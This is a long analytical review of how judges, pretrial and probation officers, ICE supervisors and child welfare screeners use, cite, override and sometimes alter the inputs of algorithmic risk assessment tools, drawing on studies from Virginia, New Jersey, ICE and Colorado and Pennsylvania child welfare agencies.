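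The legal pressure came from judges' conflicting duties to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions that would do so. Many resolved the conflict by comparing the score with the charge. Judge Garcia described setting aside a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing about 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a defendant's low score. She ordered the man's detention because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

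Judge Garcia had a specific reason each time, and she had noted that the scores did not take weapons into account. Advocates of human oversight hope officials will make this kind of correction. Esthappan is more critical, arguing that judges let their moral views of particular charges determine which scores counted, when the tools were meant to reduce the influence of such views. The interviews cannot show who is right, because that depends on what the defendants did, or would have done, after release.

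Political pressure gave judges a reason to cite a score in public. In two of the four counties, they had to stand for re-election. A judge who releases someone who then hurts another person may be in the news the next day, while nobody finds out if a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. One court called the fear of such coverage the local newspaper "rule". Citing a score offers some protection, because the judge can attribute part of the decision to the tool. Judge Hall admitted that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" when a victim wanted the defendant locked up and the judge intended to set a bond.

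Most hearings Esthappan observed began with the judge saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score was politically unhelpful, judges habitually prefaced it with "despite" and added a brief moral assessment of the case. Citing scores in these ways differs from selective adherence, because a judge can cite a score without having followed it.

Esthappan concludes that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. This is plausible, since judges face no political penalty for being harsher than a score suggests. But in the frankest admission in the study, Judge Hall described using a score to defend leniency against a victim's wishes, and Judge Garcia was sometimes harsher and sometimes more lenient than scores suggested. The evidence that judges cite scores selectively is therefore stronger than the evidence that they mostly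 do so to justify harsh decisions. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure the effect on decisions.

### Virginia's judges and their sentencing records

For *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan compared what judges in Virginia said with what judges there did. Since 2002, Virginia courts have used a short worksheet for people convicted of certain drug, larceny and fraud offences whom the sentencing guidelines would send to prison or jail. It gives points for factors such as age, gender and criminal record. If the total is below a cut-off, the worksheet recommends an alternative such as probation, treatment or a local jail term instead of state prison. The state's sentencing commission aimed to set the cut-off so that about 85% of the people below it would have no new felony conviction within three years.

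In the 2016 fiscal year, judges gave an alternative sentence to 1,433 of the 3,396 people with a low-risk score (42.2%) and to 941 of the 4,020 people with a higher score (23.4%). Judges therefore did not follow most of the worksheet's recommendations for an alternative sentence, and about four in ten of the alternative sentences they gave went to people for whom the worksheet had not recommended one.

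Individual judges gave alternatives to between 7% and 85% of their low-risk offenders. Some of that spread is probably chance, because Virginia's 161 circuit judges would have had only about 21 low-risk cases each on average, and a few unusual cases can change a judge's rate substantially. The rates for the state's 31 judicial circuits are more reliable, because each circuit had about 110 such cases on average. Those rates still ranged from 22% to 67%, which is too wide a range for chance alone to explain. Garrett and Monahan caution that courts may differ in the offenders they see and the resources they have.

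The two scholars also surveyed all 161 judges, and 85 replied. About half said they always or almost always considered the worksheet's result, and about a third said they usually did. One sceptic paid it "very little attention" and added, "I also don't go to psychics." The only training new judges received on the worksheet was two slides in a 26-slide presentation.

Many judges considered the result, yet judges in the state declined most of the low-risk recommendations. A possible reason is that seven in ten surveyed judges rated the available alternatives, such as outpatient drug or mental health programmes, as less than adequate. One judge said that a referral to the local mental health service took thirteen weeks to produce a first interview. In a related analysis, Garrett and Monahan found that districts with more treatment services also imposed more alternatives to jail. A judge could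 believe the score and still send the person to prison because there was nowhere else to send them. The record would show a departure from the tool, even though the judge accepted its prediction.

### When lawyers argue over the score

Someone other than the judge may notice an error. For *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) observed pretrial hearings in New Jersey, interviewed lawyers and analysed data from more than 560 cases. The state requires judges to consider the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many American courts use. It uses a defendant's age, criminal history and current charge to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no warning about violence (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021, *The Intuitive-Override Model*). A separate set of rules, the decision-making framework, turns these results into a recommendation.

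In New Jersey, the framework also lists crimes for which the recommendation must be "No Release", whatever the score. A defendant with a low score can therefore have a recommendation against release, in which case the judge cannot follow both the score and the recommendation. State law requires judges to consider the arguments of the prosecution and the defence as well.

Some lawyers attacked the tool's variables, its calculations or its accuracy for a particular defendant. Others argued that the court had used it improperly, even if the calculation was correct. Lawyers had no fixed opinion of the tool, and challenged or defended it depending on what each case required. Robson found that judges used these arguments to make sense of conflicts between the score and the recommendation. In the rare hearings where lawyers did not make certain arguments, judges followed the expected patterns less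 often.

Relying on lawyers to catch errors is more realistic than relying on a hurried judge. A defence lawyer has a strong motive to find mistakes that make a client look dangerous, and a prosecutor has a similar motive to find mistakes that make a defendant look safe. But this check works only if the defendant has a lawyer. In three of the four counties Esthappan studied, judges described a shortage of public defenders that frequently left people unrepresented, so a mistaken high score could easily go unchallenged there.

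Robson calls New Jersey's approach "institutional algorithmic aversion" because lawmakers required the tool while limiting its authority. Departures from the scores are therefore part of the design, although Robson warns that they give lawyers room to undo the reform. *Judging Risk* presents New Jersey as a success and reports that its pretrial jail population fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. But the state also moved away from money bail, so the fall does not show how closely judges followed the scores.

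### What judges mean when they say they agree

Survey evidence seems to conflict with the findings from Pennsylvania. For *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2019) surveyed judges, prosecutors, defenders and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions. According to Esthappan, 63% of the judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations.

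The difference is partly due to the tools. A pretrial judge gets a score or recommendation that bears directly on the decision, while a Pennsylvania judge gets a vague label about ordering a report. The survey answers are also weaker evidence of influence than they appear, because a judge can agree with a score that did not affect the decision.

DeMichele and some of the same colleagues interviewed judges in three jurisdictions that had adopted the Public Safety Assessment early. The judges who liked it most tended to see it as confirming decisions they had already made. They thought it would be more useful to younger and less experienced colleagues. Many Pennsylvania judges held the same view, and seven of the 15 whom Pruss interviewed said their own sentencing was better than other judges'. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%,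 and the two together about 80%. The researchers did not test these figures, but a judge who uses the tool only to confirm decisions could not improve that much, because every decision would be the same without it.

The Virginia figures show how much agreement can arise without any influence. Judges' decisions matched the worksheet in 4,512 of 7,416 cases, or 61%, counting both the low-risk people who received an alternative and the higher-risk people who did not. Suppose the judges had handed out the same number of alternative sentences at random. The worksheet put 45.8% of people in the low-risk group, and judges gave alternatives to 32.0% of everyone, so the expected match would be:

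0.458 × 0.320 + 0.542 × 0.680 ≈ 0.52

Chance alone would therefore produce a match in about 52% of cases. The remaining nine percentage points may not be due to the worksheet either, because it favours people with short criminal records, and many judges would do the same without seeing it.

If the same judges answered both survey questions, at least 16% said they usually decided in line with the recommendations but did not say they usually agreed with the scores. Some of them may have been deferring to a tool they doubted, or protecting themselves from criticism. Others may have accepted the recommendation but not the score, since the two can differ, as they do in New Jersey.

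Scores probably change some decisions. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that it was hard to accept releasing someone charged with a serious burglary, but that data from a million cases indicated the person would not commit another. The data seem to have persuaded this judge to go against instinct. Still, neither this judge nor a colleague who claims to use the score only as confirmation can know what they would have decided without it. In the courts that Esthappan studied, pretrial officers presented the score before the judge ruled, so it could have influenced a judge who sincerely believed the decision was independent. DeMichele and colleagues could not compare the interviews with a count of how often judges followed the tool, because the three sites did not keep consistent records. Even a complete count would have shown only how often judges' decisions matched the tool. To measure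 the score's influence, researchers need similar cases that judges decide with and without it.

### Citing a score after the decision

The same judge could ignore scores when making decisions, cite them selectively and truthfully report agreeing with most of them. For example, a judge might form a view from the charge and the criminal record. The score draws on much of the same information, so it usually supports that view. The judge mentions the score when the decision might be unpopular, and says "despite the score" when the two conflict. This judge would cite scores regularly and report a high rate of agreement in a survey, but no score would have affected any decision.

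Nobody in this example checks the scores. If a pretrial officer mistakenly enters another person's conviction, and the resulting high score supports the detention the judge already favours, the judge has no reason to question it. The judge then cites the score in the public explanation for the detention, which gives the error the authority of a validated instrument. If a correct score conflicts with the judge's view, the judge may dismiss it just as quickly. An auditor would record the first case as agreement and the second as an override, although the judge examined neither score. A defence lawyer who exposed the error might not help the client, because the detention never depended on the score.

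Requiring written reasons would address only part of this. Two-thirds of the Virginia judges opposed having to explain why they had denied a low-risk offender an alternative sentence, and some complained about the extra time. Kentucky's supreme court required judges to give written reasons if they imposed cash bail on defendants with low or moderate scores, but *Judging Risk* reports that some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". Both rules also apply only to judges who depart from the tool, so a judge who agrees with a mistaken score does not have to explain anything.

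## How officers alter what goes into a tool

Pretrial officers collect much of the information behind the risk scores that judges see. A Virginia officer who disagrees with the tool's recommendation can override it openly, but must give the court a written justification, and state guidelines limit such overrides to 15% of recommendations. The officer can instead change an answer on the form, which takes seconds and needs no justification. The court then receives a recommendation that seems to come straight from the tool. An officer who wants a particular result therefore has good reason to change the answers before the score is final.

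In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) documented such practices through interviews with 74 people. Twenty-six were supervisors or data analysts in pretrial services across 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia, where Riley interviewed staff from 22 of the 35 pretrial agencies and 16 public defenders. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and watch bail hearings. Riley did not count cases, so the study shows how officers alter assessments but not how often they do it.

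### From the jail interview to the recommendation

Every pretrial agency in Virginia uses the same tool and case management system. The rules are in the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual* (2021).

Jail staff can affect a bail decision without using the tool, because they have to arrange the jail interview that begins the assessment. Pretrial officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined, to save themselves the trouble. Other jail staff asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the agency without explaining what it was or why the interview mattered. A pretrial manager raised the problem with the sheriff and concluded that little would change. If the interview doesn't happen, the defendant has no score, and the pretrial officer picks a reason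 from a menu that includes "declined the interview". A public defender told Riley that a note about a lack of cooperation "is used against the client".

If the interview goes ahead, the pretrial officer answers questions on eight risk factors. A felony drug, theft or fraud charge adds three points. Current supervision, another pending charge, a criminal record and a history of drug abuse add two points each. Two or more missed court dates, two or more violent convictions and unemployment add one point each. The maximum score is 14. The software checks the answers about convictions and missed court dates against another part of the form. The answers about employment and drug abuse depend more on the officer's judgement.

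The manual counts defendants as employed if they worked "regularly and consistently" for at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether a defendant paid tax on the income, because the question was really about "structured use of time". His reading fits the manual, which doesn't mention tax. A colleague in the same agency said that defendants had to work 30 hours and that "odd jobs" did not count. The 30-hour threshold contradicts the manual, although the colleague apparently believed it was the rule.

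Drug abuse is harder to define. The manual describes it as persistent and chronic use and lists six possible signs, any one of which can be enough. One sign is that the defendant received drug treatment "in the past", with no limit on how long ago. One officer looked for counselling, convictions or positive tests. An officer elsewhere relied only on conversation and noted that "a while" could mean two or three years to an officer but three days to an addict.

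The officer then clicks a button, and the software adds up the points and assigns a risk level from 1 to 6. An officer who dislikes the result can go back to the questions. One officer said of defendants on the borderline between release and detention, "I will go back and play with it and change it." This officer tried different answers about employment and drug abuse to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually stayed the same, but when it changed, the officer sometimes kept the new answer, "if I think it is legitimate".

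A table known as the Praxis turns the risk level and the type of charge into a recommendation. According to *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview* (Rose, 2018), the recommendation changes from release to detention at five points for a violent felony or firearm charge, nine for a violent misdemeanour, and 11 for the other charges in the table. Each type of charge has only one such threshold, which probably explains why a different answer usually left the recommendation unchanged.

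### How one answer can change a recommendation

Consider an invented defendant who faces a violent felony charge and has a steady job of 25 hours a week. The defendant has an earlier conviction (two points) and another charge pending (two points), but none of the other risk factors. The two officers who disagreed about employment would score this person differently:

- Under the manual's 20-hour rule, the defendant is employed and has 4 points. This is Level 2, and the recommendation is release with weekly meetings.
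- Under the colleague's 30-hour rule, the defendant is unemployed and has 5 points. This is Level 3, and the recommendation is detention.

The estimated risk changes much less than the recommendation. In the data behind the current scoring, unemployment multiplied the odds of failure by 1.249, where failure meant missing court, a new arrest or breaking the conditions of release. About 9.8% of people at Level 2 failed, which is odds of 0.098 / 0.902, or about 0.109. Multiplying by 1.249 gives odds of about 0.136, and converting back to a probability gives:

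0.136 / 1.136 ≈ 0.12

This calculation is rough, because the 9.8% is an average across all types of charge. But it suggests that the officer's reading of one word raises the estimated risk from about 10% to 12%, while the recommendation changes from release to jail.

The drug question has more influence on the risk level. Levels 2 to 5 each cover only two points, so answering yes to it always raises the level if the other answers total between 1 and 10 points.

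### Persuading the judge

After the tool makes its recommendation, the officer prepares a report for the court. The case system lets the officer enter a different staff recommendation, which counts as a formal override. It also lets the officer describe "mitigating/aggravating" circumstances without overriding, which Riley notes is one way to get around the 15% limit. Some officers never override because they believe the tool works best when they apply it faithfully. Another officer overrode the tool so often that the state questioned him.

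Officers overrode the tool for several reasons. Some thought safety covered more than the missed court dates and new arrests the tool predicts. One officer also worried about overdoses, and asked what she was supposed to do with a homeless daily heroin user who had no family or friends. Another worried about uncertainty when a person with no record faced an arson charge, and would recommend release only with a plan involving local community services.

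Other officers were protecting themselves. One did not recommend bond for people charged with child sex offences "based just on the optics of the charge", although such defendants often had no record. An officer who recommended against bond in rape cases, so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency for a later crime, said "let the judge override me". This officer was relying on the judge to correct a recommendation that might be too harsh, but a judge who fears bad publicity has little reason to do so. One agency took a less drastic step after prosecutors blamed its staff for recommendations. It added a disclaimer to every report saying that the recommendation came from the software and did not represent anyone's opinion.

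Removing formal overrides does not stop officers from influencing decisions. In one place without overrides, the head of pretrial services built a rapport with the judges, took cake to their meetings and arranged for her supervisors' own narratives to go into the case documents. Kentucky uses the Public Safety Assessment, which needs no interview, and calculates the scores in state-run call centres. This leaves officers less room to alter the answers, but they still write investigative reports for judges and can choose which details to stress.

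Tools that don't use interviews also leave room for interpretation if the state does not centralise the scoring. The Public Safety Assessment counts earlier violent convictions, but someone has to decide which local crimes are violent. A rural pretrial manager in another state said it was "nuts" that the state agency had told each jurisdiction to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to it.

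### Riley's taxonomy of overrides

Riley calls all these interventions overrides and classifies them by four attributes, which seemed to guide officers' choices. Formality is the extent to which rules or conventions govern the practice. Traceability is whether a record exists and identifies the officer. Observability is who can see the practice, and enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule. On these definitions, four practices from the fieldwork compare roughly as follows:

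| Practice | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a different staff recommendation | State policy governs it | The case system records it as an override | The court sees the written reasons | It breaks a rule if the officer exceeds the 15% limit |
| Describing mitigating or aggravating circumstances | The case system has a field for it | The case system records it, but not as an override | The court sees the comment | It breaks no clear rule |
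| Changing an answer to get another recommendation | It is informal | The form contains the answer but not the motive | Usually only the officer knows | It breaks a rule only if the answer contradicts the manual |
| Falsely reporting that a defendant declined | It is informal | The record shows only a refusal | Jail staff know, and the defendant may not | It is presumably misconduct, but the pretrial agency cannot prove it |

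The 15% limit applies only to the first practice, so an officer close to the limit has a reason to use the others.

The taxonomy deliberately leaves out motives and whether a practice favours release or detention. Riley explains that officers with the same motive can make opposite decisions. One officer who worries about a defendant's addiction may recommend jail, while another may recommend release with counselling.

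### Completing an assessment without using it

Officers who change answers care about the tool's result. Viglione, Rudes and Taxman (2015), in *Misalignment in Supervision*, found the opposite attitude in two adult probation settings. Officers almost always completed the required risk and needs assessment but rarely used the scores to decide how to supervise someone, a clear case of decoupling. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *Danielle Rudes* adds that officers administered the assessment in different ways. *Individualizing risk* (2017), an ethnographic study, found a similar attitude among California parole staff, who trusted their experience and moral judgement over actuarial tools.

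Officers who have no use for a tool's score have little reason to answer its questions carefully. This does little immediate harm if nobody uses the score, but the answers stay on file and may mislead anyone who later relies on the score or tests the tool.

Officers' judgements may be skewed in one direction, whereas careless answers might be expected to err about equally in both. In *Sensing probation in Canada*, Taylor (2023) draws on six years as a probation practitioner in a large Canadian city, reporting that evaluators tend to adjust risk ratings upward and connecting this with the software's visual design. This is one practitioner's account, but Virginia officers' fear of blame would push them in the same direction.

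### How US immigration enforcement changed its own tool

An agency can alter a tool on a much larger scale than its officers can. Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain people it arrests for immigration violations. For *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the scoring rules through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. The tool scores flight risk and risk to public safety separately, then combines the scores. A supervisor approves or changes the result. According to The Intercept (2020), the tool originally had four possible outcomes: detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, or referral to a supervisor.

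In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of the recommendations. Many overrides reflected local policy. For example, some field offices automatically detained anyone with a drink-driving offence, while others set a bond of $25,000. In January 2014, rather than make the offices follow the tool, ICE changed its scoring, partly to match "the actual Detain/Release decisions" that staff were making. It raised the severity of drug possession and lowered the maximum score for a low public safety risk from four to three. As a result, the tool no longer recommended release for someone with a single possession charge in the past five years. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based these changes on supervisors' decisions, not on evidence that people previously rated low-risk had committed new crimes.

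Some of the 2014 changes made the tool more lenient. ICE lowered the severity ratings for petty larceny and illegal re-entry, and gave more weight to family ties. Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* cites official figures showing that the override rate fell from nearly 22% in the first year to 7.6% after the changes.

The changes to the tool may not account for the whole fall. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, during which ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They found that officers' rate of disagreement halved within a year while a single version was in use, perhaps because officers were getting used to it. But they also found that ICE repeatedly edited the tool to reduce disagreement, which was more common when the tool rated someone low-risk.

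In February 2015, ICE changed the scoring again to reflect the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after January 1, 2014 now added 14 points for flight risk. Nine points were enough for a high rating, so someone could be rated a high flight risk just for having arrived recently. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

On June 5, 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the tool's release recommendation. Reuters reported the change in June 2018, and the Department of Homeland Security confirmed it in a statement to Quartz. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, explains that the tool could still refer cases to a supervisor, but did so two-thirds less often and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment”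 system to recommend detention* therefore exaggerates slightly in saying that the tool now always gave the answer "detain". *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* points out that the 2015 and 2017 changes together left detention without bond as the tool's only substantive recommendation.

Hausman compared decisions before and after the June 2017 date and found that the share of people released, including on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* instead cites the number of people without criminal records whom ICE detained, which tripled to more than 43,000 in 2017. But that number also depends on how many such people ICE arrested, so Hausman's comparison is better evidence of the tool's effect.

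Staff could still override the tool, but this did little to protect people from the change. Before June 2017, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterward, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

### What the records no longer show

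Suppose a Virginia officer handles 100 cases, openly overrides the recommendation in ten, and changes answers to get a different recommendation in ten others. The audit log will show 90% agreement, although the officer altered the result in 20 cases. Rose cites a study in which Virginia officers trained on the Praxis followed its recommendations 80% of the time, but that figure would also count as agreement any cases in which officers changed answers to get the recommendation they wanted.

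Another reason ICE's records became less informative is that the 2014 changes moved some people from a release recommendation to "supervisor to determine". A supervisor who detained one of them no longer had to override the tool or explain the decision. An auditor looking only at the log would see fewer overrides, even if supervisors were detaining the same people as before.

Altered answers also distort tests of the tool's accuracy. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 released defendants have a history of drug abuse, and 20% of them fail, compared with 10% of the other 800. Suppose officers wrongly record no drug abuse for 50 of the 200 and wrongly record it for 50 of the 800, without regard to their risk. The recorded failure rates become 17.5% for people listed as having a history of drug abuse and 10.6% for everyone else, so drug abuse seems less predictive than it is.

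The distortion goes the other way if officers use the mark to express a well-founded worry. Suppose they correctly mark all 200 but also mark 50 other people who worry them for different reasons, and 30% of those 50 fail. The recorded failure rates become 22% for people with the mark and 8.7% for people without it, so drug abuse seems more predictive than it is. A developer who retrained the tool on these records might give drug abuse more points, and those points would also count against defendants with a drug history who had never worried an officer.

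Detention also limits the evidence available for building a tool, because nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Virginia's 2016 revision used 14,383 cases in which a pretrial agency had supervised the defendant, so its data could not show whether defendants who stayed in jail had needed to be there.

ICE retrained the tool by hand when it adjusted the scores to match supervisors' decisions. Evans and Koulish asked for the data that justified the risk factors and their weights, but received no documents showing where the factors or weights came from.

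### When the officer is right

Some rules deserve correction. After the January 2014 changes, two minor traffic offences within five years were enough for ICE's tool to rate someone a medium risk to public safety. These could include driving without a licence, which was common in states that refused licences to people without proof of immigration status. ICE removed such offences from the public safety score in February 2015, the same correction a supervisor would have made by disregarding them a year earlier.

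ICE's instructions could also produce misleading answers. One training example described a man who had been strongly connected with a gang in his teens but had since distanced himself from it. The manual told officers to score him as a gang affiliate and give him as many points as an active member. An officer who left out those points would have broken the rule but described the man more accurately.

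Riley also argues that officers' judgement can help in unusual cases, because the training data contain few similar people. The Virginia officer who ignored tax when scoring employment had a reasonable view of what the question was for. But officers can be just as confident when they are wrong. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that overrides in federal supervision did not improve prediction.

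When an officer hides a good correction in the answers, the defendant benefits, but the agency gets no sign that the rule is wrong, and the next defendant may have a less sympathetic officer. An open override at least gives the agency something to investigate. ICE had a record of its supervisors' overrides and explanations, but it used them to make the tool match what supervisors were already doing.

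## Recorded meetings and interviews in child welfare

At meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, child welfare staff reach a decision, look at the risk score and then consider whether to change their minds. Judges at pretrial hearings, by contrast, often have the score before they rule. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed video recordings of 41 of the Douglas County meetings, which covered 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The transcripts show what staff said when a score confirmed or contradicted their decision.

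### The Douglas County tool

Each screening team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, who decide together whether to investigate a report. In February 2019 the county introduced a decision aid that scores each report from 1 to 20 on the chance that authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The Centre for Social Data Analytics developed it using 221,519 records from the greater Denver area, each covering one child in one report.

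The model has 460 predictors. Of these, 218 describe the family's use of public benefits, and 155 describe earlier contact with child welfare services or juvenile justice. The rest cover age and gender, open cases, and the number and roles of the people named in the current report, but no predictor describes what the caller said had happened.

Like the Dutch police's system, the model is a logistic regression, but with a refinement called the lasso. The software chooses the weights b that minimise:

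prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₆₀|)

The second term penalises large weights, so predictors that add little to accuracy end up with a weight of zero. A more complex method did better in tests, but the developers preferred the lasso partly because it was easier to interpret. This did little to help the screening teams, because they could see the score and the removal rate for each score but not the predictors behind them.

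Each score covers an equal share of the records from greater Denver, so a 20 puts a child among the riskiest 5%. The removal rate rose unevenly, from below 5% for every score under 9 to 35% for a score of 20, so even the highest score did not mean removal was likely.

### Why staff decide before they see the score

The county considered showing the score first, which could save time and stop staff from settling on a view and then looking for evidence to support it. But some feared that teams would see a high score and order an investigation without further thought. After simulated meetings and a four-week trial of both sequences, the county decided to show the score last.

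Because the team sees the score only after making a decision, it has to form its own view, which makes simple deference harder. Having a decision to defend may also encourage selective adherence. The county's later randomised trial compared teams with and without the score. It did not compare teams that saw the score before deciding with teams that saw it afterwards, so it cannot show how large either effect is. Showing the score second also helps researchers, because staff have to discuss any change of mind aloud.

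In the simulations, staff strongly agreed that scores helped them think more critically and look beyond the immediate allegation. The staff also learned how each case had turned out, which no team can know at a real meeting.

### How the teams reacted

Staff spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, though some reports took one minute and others 40. They spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and nearly three on their first discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score if the team had one.

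Staff welcomed scores that matched their own views, saying that one low score "sounds about right" and another "makes sense". Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision.

Scores in the middle frustrated staff. One caseworker called them "useless", and another described a 12 as "a very neutral number". A team unsure whether to investigate looked up the score, found an 8 and reacted with "It's like, eh?" The team had partly misread the score. An 8 meant a removal rate below 5%, less than a seventh of the rate for a 20, even though it looks like the middle of a 20-point scale. The removal rates were on the screen, but staff discussed only the scores. If they had agreed beforehand how much risk justified an investigation, the 8 could have helped them decide.

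When a score conflicted with their decision, staff usually looked for a flaw in the tool and kept the decision. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed, both after high scores. In the first, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open report. A caseworker felt uncomfortable after seeing a score of 20, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the earlier report. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so the share of scores that changed a decision was higher than two in 207, but such changes were still rare.

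The researchers also ran a logistic regression of the decision to investigate on the score and found no significant association (b = −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). But the estimate is imprecise. On these figures, a ten-point increase in the score could go with anything from about 60% lower to about 80% higher odds of an investigation. The transcripts therefore provide better evidence that scores had little influence than the regression does.

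A weak association would also predate the tool. The developers scored reports the county received in 2016 and early 2017, before it had the tool, and found that staff had investigated 46% of children with a score of 1 and fewer than 60% of those with a score of 20.

The Douglas County staff showed selective adherence in real meetings, but little algorithm aversion. Unlike the police whom Brayne and Christin observed, they did not seem to see the tool as a threat to their authority. They looked up the scores as instructed, and often tried to guess them first.

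### Sound and mistaken reasons

The developers' list of predictors provides a check on some of the staff's explanations. Their best-founded complaint was that the score did not account for the new report. In one case, a child was injured in an altercation with the mother. A caseworker said that the team would investigate regardless of the score, and correctly noted that the score did not reflect the injury. Staff also considered who was making the allegation, and were wary of adults in the middle of a divorce. The model had no information about callers' motives.

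Other explanations relied on adult criminal records, which the model did not use. Staff could see parents' records and assumed that the model used them too, so they expected high scores for parents with long records. One caseworker thought a score was "probably low" because the only history was a single drink-driving charge.

Staff also underestimated what the tool included. They defended four decisions not to investigate by saying that the family was already in contact with social workers or that a parent already had a referral to counselling. They thought the tool lacked this context, but its predictors included open child welfare cases. However, it could not take into account a state rule that let staff deal with new concerns within an existing assessment. The rule was a good reason not to open a second investigation, but it did not make the score wrong, since a child in such a family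 might still face a high risk of removal.

Some of the staff's explanations did not fit their own account of the tool. One team decided not to investigate a report of neglect with a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the score was too high because it missed reassuring details, such as that the child "gets soap to wash himself". But the score hardly drew on the new report, so mild details there could not explain why it was high. Another team dismissed a 19 because the earlier concerns were "from the past", but so was most of the information behind the scores that staff welcomed.

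Staff have to decide whether an allegation meets the legal conditions for an investigation, and even an accurate score may not answer that question. The county warned them in training that the score would not settle such questions. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, report a similar problem at two county agencies. Staff there, especially supervisors, considered the tool a compelling source of extra information, but they also said it fitted poorly with the content of reports and with legal requirements.

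### What social workers say in interviews

Interviews give a more favourable picture of how workers use these tools. Snow interviewed 13 practitioners in the United States and Britain about three tools used in children's services. Nine said they were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool, five said it had no effect on their decisions, and one deferred to it. Two people are counted in two categories. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool in daily work, so their answers were hypothetical.

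These findings do not necessarily conflict with the transcripts. One of Snow's interviewees said the tool had "definitely led us to change a decision", and a caseworker from either of the two Douglas County meetings could truthfully say the same. Snow's categories describe whether a worker is willing to change a decision, which rarely happened in the transcripts. Some interviewees were comfortable with the tool because its output usually matched their own judgement, and Snow recognised this as confirmation bias.

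Snow gave the practitioners three invented cases and found signs of bias in seven of the nine who combined the tool with their own judgement. In one case, the tool rated a boy as low-risk apart from poor school attendance, but staff had wrongly closed an almost identical case the week before. Several practitioners said they would be more cautious. Snow attributed this to the undue influence of a vivid memory, but accepted that it might be a rational response to new evidence. The caution seems defensible, because a recent mistake in a nearly identical case is relevant.

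In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) used interviews and observation to study nine call screeners and four supervisors who worked with the Allegheny County tool. As in Douglas County, workers guessed scores, disregarded mid-range ones and knew little about the model. The county had withheld details to stop them from manipulating the inputs. Workers experimented instead, for example by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed.

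Workers were partly right about what affected the score. They correctly believed that younger children and repeated reports raised it. They also thought that naming more people raised it, which was true for parents and alleged perpetrators but not for children, who lowered it. One supervisor believed that receiving public assistance counted against a family, although the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018. Withholding details of the model from workers may not have prevented manipulation. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering allegation types, in case this raised the score unfairly.

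Allegheny workers were under more pressure to follow the score. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services explains that the software defaults to an investigation for reports it classes as high-risk, and to no investigation when the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do, but must explain in writing why they are not investigating a high-risk report. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the tool. Some admitted to following a high score against their own judgement.

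The default and the monitoring seem the more likely causes of this difference from Douglas County, because Douglas County's tool did not preselect a decision. The order of work probably does not explain it, since *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that Allegheny call screeners also made a recommendation before they ran the tool.

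### What recordings add and what they miss

An Allegheny call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. A researcher then watched the same screener see a high score and switch from closing a report to recommending an investigation. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was not high enough to trigger the default. Similarly, the practitioner whom Snow classed as deferring said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags, the practitioner said she would investigate at once, although in the example she knew the child and had seen no cause for concern.

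Recordings are useful because they don't depend on workers' memories or how workers see themselves. They can also reveal habits that workers don't mention in interviews because they seem normal, such as never questioning a score that matches their own judgment.

A transcript still cannot show what someone thought but did not say. Staff knew a score was coming and often tried to guess it, so an expected high score may have influenced their first decision. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score", but any reversal would have happened after the meeting. Eiermann and colleagues also could not follow individual caseworkers from one meeting to the next, so a few confident people may have accounted for much of the dismissiveness.

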